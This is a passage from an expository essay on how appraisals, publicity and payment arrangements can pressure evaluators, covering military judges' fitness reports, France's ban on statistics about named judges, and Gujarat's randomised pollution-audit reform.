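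Chief Judge Larson's main opinion in *United States v. Mitchell* (1993) described how the reports worked. The Judge Advocate General's assistant for military justice, or that assistant's deputy, drafted them each year, and the Judge Advocate General could accept, change or reject the draft. The forms included marks on judgement for all officers, on loyalty and cooperation for Marines, and on organisational support and working relations for Navy officers. They also ranked judges against officers of the same grade.

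A rater can use a ranking to punish a judge without mentioning any decision. There were five Navy judges besides Larson, so one of them had to rank last. A judge who fell from second to fourth would have no statement in the report to challenge.

The assistant who drafted the reports had a personal interest in the court's decisions because he had to carry them out, including any that struck down a policy he had approved. He was also a Marine colonel in the same comparison group as the court's three Marine judges, so he could move up if one of them was rated lower.

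Larson's court upheld the system. The law forbade the Judge Advocate General to punish judges for their rulings, and the court presumed that he would obey it. The court also thought that his duty to keep military justice fair gave him a reason to protect independent judges. Larson admitted that a subtle change in a rating's grade or wording could end an officer's career, and that the complaints procedures might not correct the harm. He relied little on those procedures and trusted instead in the integrity of the Judge Advocate General and the judges.

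The court had some evidence of retaliation but could not determine what it showed. A retired Marine judge, Jonathan Rubens, swore that he had received mediocre reports after helping to overturn convictions in several prominent cases. He was then not promoted to colonel. The former assistant who had drafted the reports swore that judicial decisions had not influenced them. Larson found many other possible explanations for the setbacks and declined to speculate. Any judge who suspects retaliation will probably face the same difficulty, because no one can tell from a mediocre report alone whether the judge did mediocre work or made unwelcome rulings.

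Mitchell's lawyer also noted that the accused had won something on appeal in nearly all the cases that the Judge Advocate General had sent on to the Court of Military Appeals. This suggested that the Judge Advocate General sided with the prosecution. But a judge of that court later pointed out that convicted people could petition it themselves, while government lawyers could reach it only through the Judge Advocate General, so most of the cases he sent would naturally be ones the government had lost.

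In *United States v. Mitchell*, Reed agreed that the conviction should stand but thought the Judge Advocate General could report on the judges only if he did the work himself, without the assistant. Staff in the assistant's office had generally refused defence interviews about how the office handled military justice, and the assistant had used lawyers from the government's side to draft replies to the defence's requests.

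The Court of Military Appeals affirmed the decision in 1994, a few months after *Weiss*. Sullivan, its chief judge, quoted the Supreme Court's statement that Judge Advocates General have no interest in the outcome of a particular case. He added that reports could not lawfully consider a judge's findings or sentences, and that no judge in Mitchell's appeal had complained of pressure. He sensed that the Navy's judges were unhappy with their reports, but said that changing the system was a job for Congress or the president.

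Judge Wiss wrote separately in the U.S. Court of Military Appeals case *United States v. Mitchell*. He agreed with the result for Mitchell but thought the reporting system had serious flaws. The judges were rated every year without knowing what the reports considered. The law barred anyone from rating their decisions, but they spent all their working time making those decisions.

Wiss also saw a circularity in relying on complaints. Complaining about a superior takes courage, so the judges who would use the procedure are the ones most likely to resist pressure anyway, while timid judges, who need the protection more, are less likely to ask for it. Criminal penalties also seemed to add little. Over four decades, the court had many times condemned improper influence, often by officers who thought they were acting properly, but Wiss knew of no reported prosecution for it.

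He gave examples of conflicts the system had already produced. In one, a new assistant to the Judge Advocate General had previously been a trial judge, and the accused in a pending appeal was challenging several of his rulings. The assistant now drafted the reports of the judges who would decide whether he had made a serious mistake.

In another of Wiss's examples, a judge may have misused protection against retaliation. A former assistant swore that he had told an appellate judge of a plan to transfer the judge to another post. According to the assistant, the judge threatened to use one of his own controversial decisions to stop the transfer, and the assistant cancelled it. The assistant insisted that his reasons for the transfer were sound. If so, the judge used a rule against retaliation to keep his post.

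Wiss ended this part of his opinion with a passage by Senior Judge Freyer of the Navy court. An old fitness report form had a box for "moral courage", defined as doing what one ought "regardless of consequences to himself". Freyer thought it a mistake to build a court whose judges needed this quality to be independent. If judges face bad consequences for doing their duty, he argued, the arrangement should change.

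The case against Freyer's view is that judges can do their jobs badly in ways unrelated to independence. Larson gave the examples of laziness and intemperate language. Judge Cox, of the higher court, found it ironic that people expect civilian judges to earn promotion on merit but object when the military tries to promote its judges that way. But he doubted that the services were wise to expose themselves to the charge that a judge's career depended on a superior's approval.

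I find Rehnquist's premise more convincing for trial judges than for the appellate judges in *Mitchell*. One verdict at one naval base makes little difference to a Judge Advocate General in Washington. But an official who is indifferent to who wins an appeal can still care a great deal about the ruling, because it can change procedure across the whole service. The Navy court had recently ruled, for instance, that the Navy's system for reviewing pretrial detention did not meet a standard set by the Supreme Court.

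### British courts-martial at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces it, considers whether an accused person's doubts about a tribunal are objectively justified. This test is easier for the accused to meet than the one in *Weiss*, and British service personnel have won several cases under it.

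In the first case, a soldier named Findlay complained that the officer who convened his court-martial had also appointed its members. That officer was closely linked to the prosecution, according to the case digest *Grieves v The United Kingdom*. Findlay won in 1997. By then, Parliament had passed a law that took these tasks away from convening officers.

Appraisals became an issue in *Case of Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2002), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that the general structure of the army's reformed court-martial system still violated the convention. According to The Independent's *Court martials in Britain 'breach human rights'*, the judges were particularly concerned about the junior officers on the panel, who had no legal training and remained subject to army discipline and reports.

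Britain's highest court disagreed a few months later in *Boyd*. The European Court of Human Rights set out Lord Bingham's reasons in its later judgment in *Cooper v. the United Kingdom*. Lord Bingham saw nothing to suggest that anyone had ever reported on a junior officer's decisions as a member of a court-martial, and he could not see how anyone would, because members swore never to reveal how they had voted. This kind of secrecy protects an evaluator who sits in a group, but not a judge who decides alone, because a superior who dislikes a group's verdict does not know whom to blame.

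Lord Bingham found no threat to the independence of the permanent presidents, officers who chaired courts-martial full time at the end of their careers. They had no real hope of promotion or fear of removal. One air force president had received annual reports, which praised his efficiency and did not mention his decisions. Lord Bingham still thought it would be better to write no reports on such officers.

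The European Court of Human Rights accepted this view in December 2003. In *Cooper*, a case about an air force court-martial, it unanimously overturned its decision in *Morris*, according to a government statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The court counted the ban on reporting on members' judicial decisions among the safeguards, along with the role of the judge advocate, the lawyer who acted as judge. It disliked the power of a non-judicial authority to alter verdicts and sentences, but a civilian appeal court always made the final decision.

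On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Royal Navy in *Grieves v. the United Kingdom*. The air force used civilian judge advocates, but the navy used serving officers and had no permanent presidents. The court also found that the navy's briefing notes for members were less detailed and less clear than the air force's, and so less effective at protecting members from outside influence. Together, these differences were enough to justify Grieves's doubts about his trial.

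The European Court of Human Rights recorded that the navy had reported only haphazardly on officers' work as judge advocates. A judge advocate's superior could ask for a summary of comments on the judge advocate's performance in court, but nobody had done this in Grieves's case, and the practice had since stopped. A later naval rule allowed only the Judge Advocate of the Fleet, an experienced civilian lawyer, to report on judicial work.

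A rule against rating judges' judicial work protects them much less when judging is a part-time job. Naval judge advocates in legal posts sat as judges for about 20 to 30 days a year. For the rest of the year they did ordinary naval work, which their naval superiors could report on for promotion. A superior who resented a ruling could mark down the officer's other work without breaking the rule.

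### Tenure for Canadian military judges

Canada's Supreme Court has put more weight on tenure. In *Généreux* (1992), it held that a general court martial was not independent because the executive had chosen the judge for that trial alone, and because no rule stopped superiors from considering an officer's conduct at a court martial when they assessed the officer's performance for pay. The court applied three conditions from an earlier case about civilian judges: security of tenure, financial security and administrative independence (BLG, 2024).

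The Supreme Court of Canada returned to the subject in *R. v. Edwards*, in which nine members of the armed forces objected to the legal requirement that their judges be military officers. They argued, in the court's summary, that divided loyalties left the judges vulnerable to pressure from the chain of command. The court rejected this argument by six to one, Schmitz (2024) reported in *Military judges are independent; dual role as military officers doesn't breach Charter*.

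By then Canadian military judges had much stronger protection than the American judges in *Weiss*. According to the Supreme Court of Canada (2024), the government could remove a judge only for cause, and only if an inquiry committee recommended it. The chain of command could not discipline judges for their judicial work, according to BLG. Judges could still be prosecuted under military law for other conduct, and this was the main weakness the nine accused had attacked.

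Justice Karakatsanis dissented because she found too little institutional separation. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which had intervened in the case, welcomed her opinion. The association had argued that service members should have the same right to an independent tribunal as civilians, and that the court should stop following *Généreux*.

The three courts reached different results partly because they set different tests. But *Grieves* and *Edwards* suggest that the absence of a bad report matters less than the judge's general position. Grieves won although nobody had reported on his judge's courtroom work. The Canadian judges held military rank but passed their court's test because their superiors could not easily remove them.

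### Judges in US agencies

American law goes further for administrative law judges, who hold formal hearings inside government agencies. At the Social Security Administration, for example, they hear appeals from people who were refused disability benefits. The agency employs the judge and pays the benefit if the claimant wins.

The Code of Federal Regulations section *Performance rating and awards*, as it stood in January 2025, bars agencies from rating an administrative law judge's job performance or giving the judge any monetary or honorary award. The statute on performance appraisal, section 4301 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, excludes these judges from its definition of an employee.

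The ban on ratings is much simpler than the military rules. It applies regardless of who would sign the report or whether the report would mention decisions, so nobody has to work out what a low mark for cooperation really meant. The ban on awards also matters, because without it an agency could stop rating judges but still pay bonuses to the ones whose decisions it liked.

Administrative law judges are still accountable for their conduct. Larson's opinion in *Mitchell* cites a 1988 ruling that insubordination and disruptive behaviour are good cause for removing a judge. Agencies can also enforce administrative and procedural requirements. The courts have tried to distinguish this kind of management from interference with judges' decisions, and there has been a good deal of litigation over the distinction.

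One such dispute led to a 1984 federal court ruling, *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*. Congress had told the Social Security Administration to review more of its judges' decisions. The agency first focused on judges who granted benefits unusually often. The judges' association sued, arguing that this pressured judges to refuse more claims.

Such a review is unfair even if every correction is right. Suppose two judges each decide 100 claims. Judge A grants 70, including 7 that should have been refused. Judge B grants 40 and wrongly refuses 7 people. If the agency checks only the claims that generous judges grant, it will find all of A's mistakes and none of B's. Judge A can escape further review by refusing more claims, whether or not those claimants deserve benefits.

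The district court found that the agency had been unjustifiably preoccupied with the rate at which judges granted benefits, and that judges could reasonably have felt pressure to grant fewer. It refused an injunction because the agency had already changed the programme. The agency had not given anyone a performance rating, but it had used a back-check aimed at only one kind of error.

### The objection that nobody manages performance

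A complete ban on ratings makes it harder to deal with judges who are slow or poorly trained. GAO's *Results-Oriented Cultures* examined how agencies hire and manage administrative law judges. It recommended that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal personnel rules, lead a review of the options for managing their performance. The review would consider whether existing practices served the agencies while protecting judges' independence. It would also look at using competencies, the skills the job requires, without letting them affect judges' pay.

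The personnel office refused in May 2013 on the grounds that the law excluded these judges from performance management. It also argued that standards, appraisals and awards set by individual agencies could damage public confidence in the judges' impartiality, and would be hard to reconcile with the principle that an agency should keep its judging separate from its other functions.

This is a good answer to a proposal to link appraisals to pay, but GAO had asked for something milder. If a judge writes unclear decisions, an agency could provide training without giving the judge a score. However, a supervisor who has a file on the judge's weaknesses may use it when deciding on assignments, even if it has no formal effect on pay. A mentor outside the judge's chain of supervision would reduce that risk.

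The ban on rating judges also does not protect them from dismissal, which depends on separate rules and on the disputed extent of the president's power to remove officials.

### Immigration judges

The ban on ratings does not cover immigration judges, who decide whether the government can deport people. They are lawyers whom the attorney general appoints and supervises within the Justice Department, not administrative law judges. Regulations require them to use independent judgement in each case, but the department has appraised their performance.

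In 2018 the department announced numerical targets, effective that October. For a satisfactory rating, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year, or nearly three every working day, and have fewer than 15% of their decisions sent back by higher bodies on appeal. The department suspended the targets in October 2021, under a different president.

Both targets could influence decisions, though neither required judges to deport more people. A judge who is behind on the quota has a reason to refuse a request for more time, even if the person needs it to find a lawyer or get documents from abroad. The limit on returned cases gives judges a reason to rule the way they think the appeal board wants. The attorney general appoints that board's members and can overrule them, so pressure to be accurate may also become pressure to agree with the department.

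The department's purpose was reasonable, because its courts had a backlog of hundreds of thousands of cases and long delays can hurt people with strong claims. A target for the whole court would have shown whether it needed more judges or better administration, without making any judge's career depend on how quickly hearings ended.

### Evidence of an effect on decisions

Courts have mostly decided these cases without evidence that appraisals change rulings. Mitchell conceded that he had no such evidence about the judges who heard his appeal. It is hard to collect because fitness reports are confidential and a ban usually covers every judge in a system at once, so there is no comparison group like the New York schools that kept marking their own exams. Targets for immigration judges were introduced and dropped within a few years, but policies, cases and the judges themselves also changed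 in that time, which makes the targets' effect hard to isolate.

The closest evidence comes from judges who face voters. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied more than 22,000 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania and reported in 2004 that judges gave longer sentences as their next election approached. An election is a stronger threat than an annual report because it decides whether a judge keeps the job, and voters are a different audience from a superior officer. But these were experienced judges deciding real cases, and the effect appeared even though nobody had told them what sentence to give.

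Mero and Motowidlo's experiment, in which students inflated their ratings after a hint about what was wanted, supports the same conclusion. A military judge usually has a fair idea of what the service would prefer, and has far more to lose than a student in an experiment. But legal training, published reasons and appeal courts also constrain judges, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

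## France's ban on statistics about individual judges

Litigants, journalists and researchers may want to rate a judge, just as the judge's superiors may, and they can do so once they have enough of the judge's decisions to count. France made this a crime in 2019, in Article 33 of a law reforming its justice system.

### What Article 33 forbids

A 2016 law required French courts to publish their decisions online for free. Parliament later agreed that courts should first remove the names of the parties and other private individuals, but its two houses disagreed about judges. The Senate wanted to prevent readers from identifying judges. The National Assembly, the lower house, preferred to restrict how readers could use judges' names, and to remove the names only if publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy.

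Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) drafted the restriction in *Amendement n° 1425*. Nobody may reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, "real or supposed". Because the ban covers effect (*ou pour effet*) as well as purpose, a researcher who only meant to study asylum law could break it by publishing a table that compared named judges.

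The ban applies to everyone, including academics and journalists as well as software companies. It also protects prosecutors, because French law counts them as *magistrats* alongside judges. A government amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 800*, extended the protection to clerks of the commercial courts, who are not civil servants.

Anyone who violates Article 33 faces the criminal code's penalties for unfairly collecting personal data, which go up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Two other articles of the code add penalties, and offenders can also face sanctions under data protection law.

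### What stays legal

Article 33 covers only the identity data of judges and clerks, so some press accounts were wrong to describe it as a ban on all legal analytics. A company may still count how often employees win claims for unfair dismissal, work out the usual award, and estimate a new client's chances. A French textbook, *Les institutions judiciaires*, explains that the law allows this kind of analysis as long as it does not re-identify the people in the decisions. In July 2026 the French legal software company Predictice was still advertising analysis of 900 types of claim on its web page *Code de l'organisation judiciaire*.

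Comparing whole courts also seems to be legal, since it doesn't require naming any judge. It could become legally risky where one judge hears every case of a certain kind, because the court's figures for those cases would describe that judge alone. Judgments must still name the judges who gave them.

It is less clear how much ordinary criticism the ban covers. Under a literal reading, a law professor who writes that a named judge interprets contracts narrowly is analysing that judge's practices. But the explanation attached to the 2018 amendment mentions profiling and ranking, such as showing that one judge is harsher than another, so a court could decide that Parliament meant to ban only those uses.

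The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, approved the ban in *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019). It accepted that profiling judges could lead to pressure on them or to strategies for choosing a court, and that either could distort the working of justice. It found that the ban neither discriminated between litigants nor upset the balance between the parties to a case. The Council added that the ban breached no other constitutional requirement, but it did not discuss freedom of expression on this point. Its formal approval covers only the sentence containing the ban, not the next one, which sets the penalties.

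### The case for the ban

Article 33 was partly a response to SupraLegem, the website of Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, Verfassungsblog, 2019) describes how Benesty published an analysis of French asylum decisions in 2016, in which some judges had rejected almost every claim and others very few. SupraLegem let the public explore these differences and look for bias in other types of case. Judges flooded Benesty with emails, and a judges' union published several critical articles.

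The judges argued that publishing statistics under their names put pressure on them to move towards the average. A judge who grants 70% of claims when colleagues grant 50% knows that granting the next one will move the figure further from the average. Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), the largest union of French judges, objects that such figures present a judge as lenient or severe without showing whether the decisions followed the law. Neither the union nor the Constitutional Council cited any measurement of this pressure. It is plausible, since a US court found that Social Security judges could reasonably have felt something similar, but in that case the judges' own employer compiled the statistics.

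The second premise is that statistics help litigants choose a favourable court. This matters only if they can influence who hears the case. Random allocation stops them choosing a judge within a court, though they may still have a choice between courts. The ban may also leave the advantage with people who profile judges in private. A working group for the justice ministry, chaired by the retired senior judge Ludet, reported in *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) that such profiling was already happening, sometimes as a way of choosing a court.

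The third premise is that exposure puts judges in danger. The union describes a judge who was collecting her son from school when another parent all but ordered her to justify an acquittal, but the press had already linked her name to the case. After hearing more than 60 people, Ludet's group could confirm only one incident that resulted directly from the published decisions, in which holidaymakers confronted a judge about past rulings. Most threats come earlier, during the trial. An angry stranger needs only a name and one decision, not a statistic, so this premise supports removing names more than it supports banning comparisons.

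Benesty, who made SupraLegem, later defended the law. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, writing as pommedeterresautee, he called the ban a "bright, enforceable line" and said it matched the unions' concern.

### How a grant rate can mislead

Suppose two judges each decide 100 claims, some strong and some weak. Both apply the same standard, granting 80% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones. Judge A works near a legal aid centre that helps people prepare good applications, so A hears more strong claims.

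| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims heard | 80 | 20 |
| Strong claims granted | 64 | 16 |
| Weak claims heard | 20 | 80 |
| Weak claims granted | 4 | 16 |
| Overall grant rate | 68% | 32% |

A newspaper could report that A is more than twice as generous as B, even though each would have decided the other's cases the same way. If A gave in to the pressure and granted only the average 50% of claims, 18 people would lose claims that A would otherwise have granted.

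The same statistic can hide a real difference. Judge C hears the same mix of claims as A but grants only 48 of the strong ones and 2 of the weak ones. C's grant rate is 50%, which looks average, but C refuses 18 people whom A or B would have accepted.

Random allocation removes most of this problem because each judge gets a similar mix of cases. Chance still produces some differences. If two judges with the same standard each decide 100 random cases and grant about half, their rates will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. Langford and Madsen found Benesty's results compelling because his sample was large and the courts had distributed the cases at random. The gap between judges who reject nearly everyone and those who reject few is also far too wide for chance to explain.

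But whether cases reach judges at random depends on how a court works. Jacques-Henri Stahl, a senior French administrative judge, gave an example in a 2019 column that appears in Conseil d’Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d’attachés d’administration de l’Etat* (2021), an exam paper for court administrators. In French administrative courts, the president of a chamber signs the orders that reject inadmissible claims for the whole chamber. Counting signatures would therefore make presidents look unusually harsh. Panels of judges decide many other cases and keep their votes secret, so outsiders can't tell how much one member influenced the result.

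These are good reasons to distrust a crude ranking, but weaker reasons for a criminal ban. A careful researcher could leave out the presidents' orders and compare judges only on similar cases, but Article 33 forbids that study too.

### The case against the ban

Statistics can reveal bias that no single decision would show. A judge could refuse 95 of 100 asylum claims while colleagues with similar cases refuse 50, and still give plausible reasons for each refusal. An appeal court that reviews one case at a time may find nothing wrong.

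Parties also have a right to ask for another judge if theirs may be biased. Lawyers who appear before France's highest courts told Ludet's group that they need to know about a judge's background to make this request. Under Article 33, a lawyer who counted the judge's past decisions to support it would risk prosecution.

The free-expression argument relies on the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state restrict speech only for a legitimate aim and only as far as necessary in a democratic society. Langford and Madsen concede that protecting judges can be a legitimate aim, since the European Court of Human Rights has accepted restrictions on destructive and unfounded attacks. They object mainly to the breadth of Article 33, which has no exception for research, and to the threat of prison. They study judges' behaviour themselves, so they had reason to worry about their own work.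 Still, protecting judges from misleading rankings does not seem to require a ban on accurate ones.

Not all French judges want more secrecy. The Syndicat de la magistrature, another judges' union, told Ludet's group that published decisions should keep judges' names. It cited the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. Several lawyers' unions agreed.

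### Places that rate judges in public

American law is nearly the opposite. Judges' names are always public, nothing restricts the reuse of decisions, and companies openly sell profiles of individual judges, according to Ludet.

Alaska, Arizona, Colorado and Utah go further, with official commissions that survey lawyers, jurors and court staff about each judge and publish the results before voters decide whether to keep the judge in office. The questions are mostly about things such as legal knowledge, courtesy and fairness. This avoids the problem of judges A and B, because a judge doesn't get a lower mark simply for hearing weaker claims.

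The surveys have a different problem, because the people filling them in may be biased. In 2011 Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters examined lawyers' ratings of judges in Clark County, Nevada, which came from a newspaper's survey rather than an official commission's. Women and judges from ethnic minorities scored lower than other measures of their performance would predict.

Voters nearly always keep the judges, so a published evaluation seldom leads to a judge losing their job. That makes it hard to tell whether the commissions change how judges decide cases. The evidence about press coverage is better. Claire Lim, James Snyder and David Strömberg studied about 1.5 million criminal sentences in American state courts and reported in 2015 that judges elected without party labels gave longer sentences when newspapers covered them more. They found no such effect among appointed judges.

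This partly supports the French judges' fear that publicity can change rulings. But the effect appeared where readers could vote the judge out, and French judges are career officials who are not elected. The study also concerned news coverage, not tables of grant rates, so the effect of publishing statistics about judges with secure jobs is still largely unknown.

### Enforcement and attempts at reform

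Ludet's group found no prosecutions under Article 33 by July 2025, but legal publishers and software companies obeyed it, which suggests that the threat of prison deters businesses with an address in France. It does little to deter foreign operators or people who search for a judge's name and keep the results to themselves.

The group recommended, almost unanimously, that courts also remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from all the decisions they publish online. Publishers and researchers could obtain fuller versions under licence. The group's proposed wording kept the ban on profiling, so a researcher with a licence would still not be allowed to compare judges.

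The union had asked for judges' names to be removed from published decisions, partly because judges can already request the removal of their own names, but often too late, as search engines may have copied them. The union also pointed out that Luxembourg conceals judges' names, although Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, had said during the original debate that no European country did so.

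An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have removed the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks from published decisions. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) proposed deleting it in *Amendement n° 26*, dated 23 June, arguing that wealthy private companies could rebuild the missing information for themselves, while citizens and independent researchers could not. The National Assembly adopted the amendment. Neither the working group's plan nor the bill's article would have lifted the ban on comparing judges.

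### Protection from superiors and protection from the public

The American bans on appraisal stop certain superiors from rating a judge's decisions, whereas Article 33 mostly restricts people who have no power over the judge's career. Senior judges in France still appraise their junior colleagues, and those appraisals count towards promotion. The senior judges can use the court's own files for this, without reusing any published data.

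In the earlier model of softening, a ban on public comparisons of judges lowers *p*, the probability of exposure, so a biased judge can bend a decision with less risk. A ban on appraisals by superiors lowers the gain *B* instead.

Where judges are elected, the public is also their superior, so publicity can itself put pressure on them. Even in France, a senior judge deciding on a promotion can read a ranking in the newspaper. The risk that rankings will influence superiors in this way is probably the best remaining argument for Article 33, but a narrower law could address it by forbidding senior judges and the justice ministry to use such rankings in appraisals and promotions, while leaving researchers free to publish them.

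## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Companies choose and pay many of their evaluators, including the accountants who audit their books, the agencies that rate their bonds and the laboratories that certify their products. In most courts, by contrast, a litigant can neither pick the judge nor pay the judge's salary.

### How fees and choice bend a finding

An evaluator who depends on repeat business can lose much more than one fee. Suppose a consultancy earns a $20,000 yearly profit from inspecting a factory and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A bad report puts up to $100,000 at risk, and more if the factory's owner warns other owners. In the earlier model of softening, the amount at risk is the gain *B*. The owner doesn't have to threaten the consultancy, because it knows when the contract comes up for renewal.

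Competition between evaluators can reward leniency. A factory owner who needs an inspection only to satisfy the law wants a favourable report at a low price. The inspectors who win the most work will then be those who are lenient and spend little on measurement.

Letting a company choose its evaluator can bias findings even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a product deserves to fail, and an honest tester has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company can try three testers and publish only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With five testers it is 67%. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this kind of shopping for credit ratings in 2009. They found that it matters more for complicated assets, because honest agencies disagree about those more often. Making the company publish every result would help, and so would assigning the tester, but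 penalties for dishonesty would not, since nobody has been dishonest.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered that plants with a high potential to pollute submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

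As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed firms that filed false reports to be decertified. But the plant still chose the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

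Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 of the plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
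- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

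Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

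The table shows how much the auditors overstated compliance, measured as the share of readings they reported as within the limit minus the share that back-checks found within it.

| Pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Water | 27 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Air | 31 percentage points | −3 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The negative figure for air means auditors reported compliance slightly less often than the back-checks did.

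Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. These firms evidently could audit properly and did so when the new system rewarded it.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution, 0.05, could easily be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants" without showing this difference.

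The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. Those slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

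*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo and colleagues' report to the study's funder, describes a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections of each plant, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

### Why the changes came as a bundle

The experiment cannot show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The researchers also expected some of the changes to fail alone. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Back-checks do less if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

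Two findings hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped. Auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system if one of their plants there had recently been back-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

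Higher income alone does not seem to explain the results, since firms that worked under both systems had the extra money but still reported less honestly at plants under the old system. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody tested random assignment and a fixed fee without back-checks. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and her colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

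### What the regulator did afterwards

Gujarat adopted random assignment and set fees without on-site back-checks, a combination that had not been tested. The regulator's leaders approved all three measures in 2012, but the changes needed the High Court's permission and took effect only in January 2015. 3ie, which funded the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that on-site back-checks had still not begun by 2019. Officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had taken up only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have caused the delay.

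Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can choose them. According to J-PAL, the plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Even without a central pool, a plant loses most of its bargaining power because it can't replace the auditor or negotiate the fee. However, an auditor can still take a bribe, and is less likely to be caught without on-site back-checks.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later checked audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from government inspections and online monitors. Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied. On-site back-checks would have made the mismatches much easier to interpret. The chapter did not compare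 audit reports from before and after the reform.

The national government has since adopted part of the Gujarat model. Its Environment Audit Rules came into force in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that they require random assignment and bar auditors from projects in which they have a personal or financial interest. In June 2026 the environment minister described third-party audits as mandatory for industries, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs pooled payment, rotation and strong penalties for misreporting.

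Under the national rules, a government officer's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the private audits merely advisory, and notes that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. An officer's visit can work as a back-check, but a company could also pressure the officer to overrule an honest auditor. The officer must give written reasons and get a senior official's approval, which offers some protection. Suspicious reversals would be easier to spot if the public could read both reports.

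### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a higher rating lets the borrower pay less interest. American rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, companies paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

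Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterwards, they rose to match Moody's. The comparison helps rule out the explanation that bonds had become safer, since Moody's would then have raised its ratings too.

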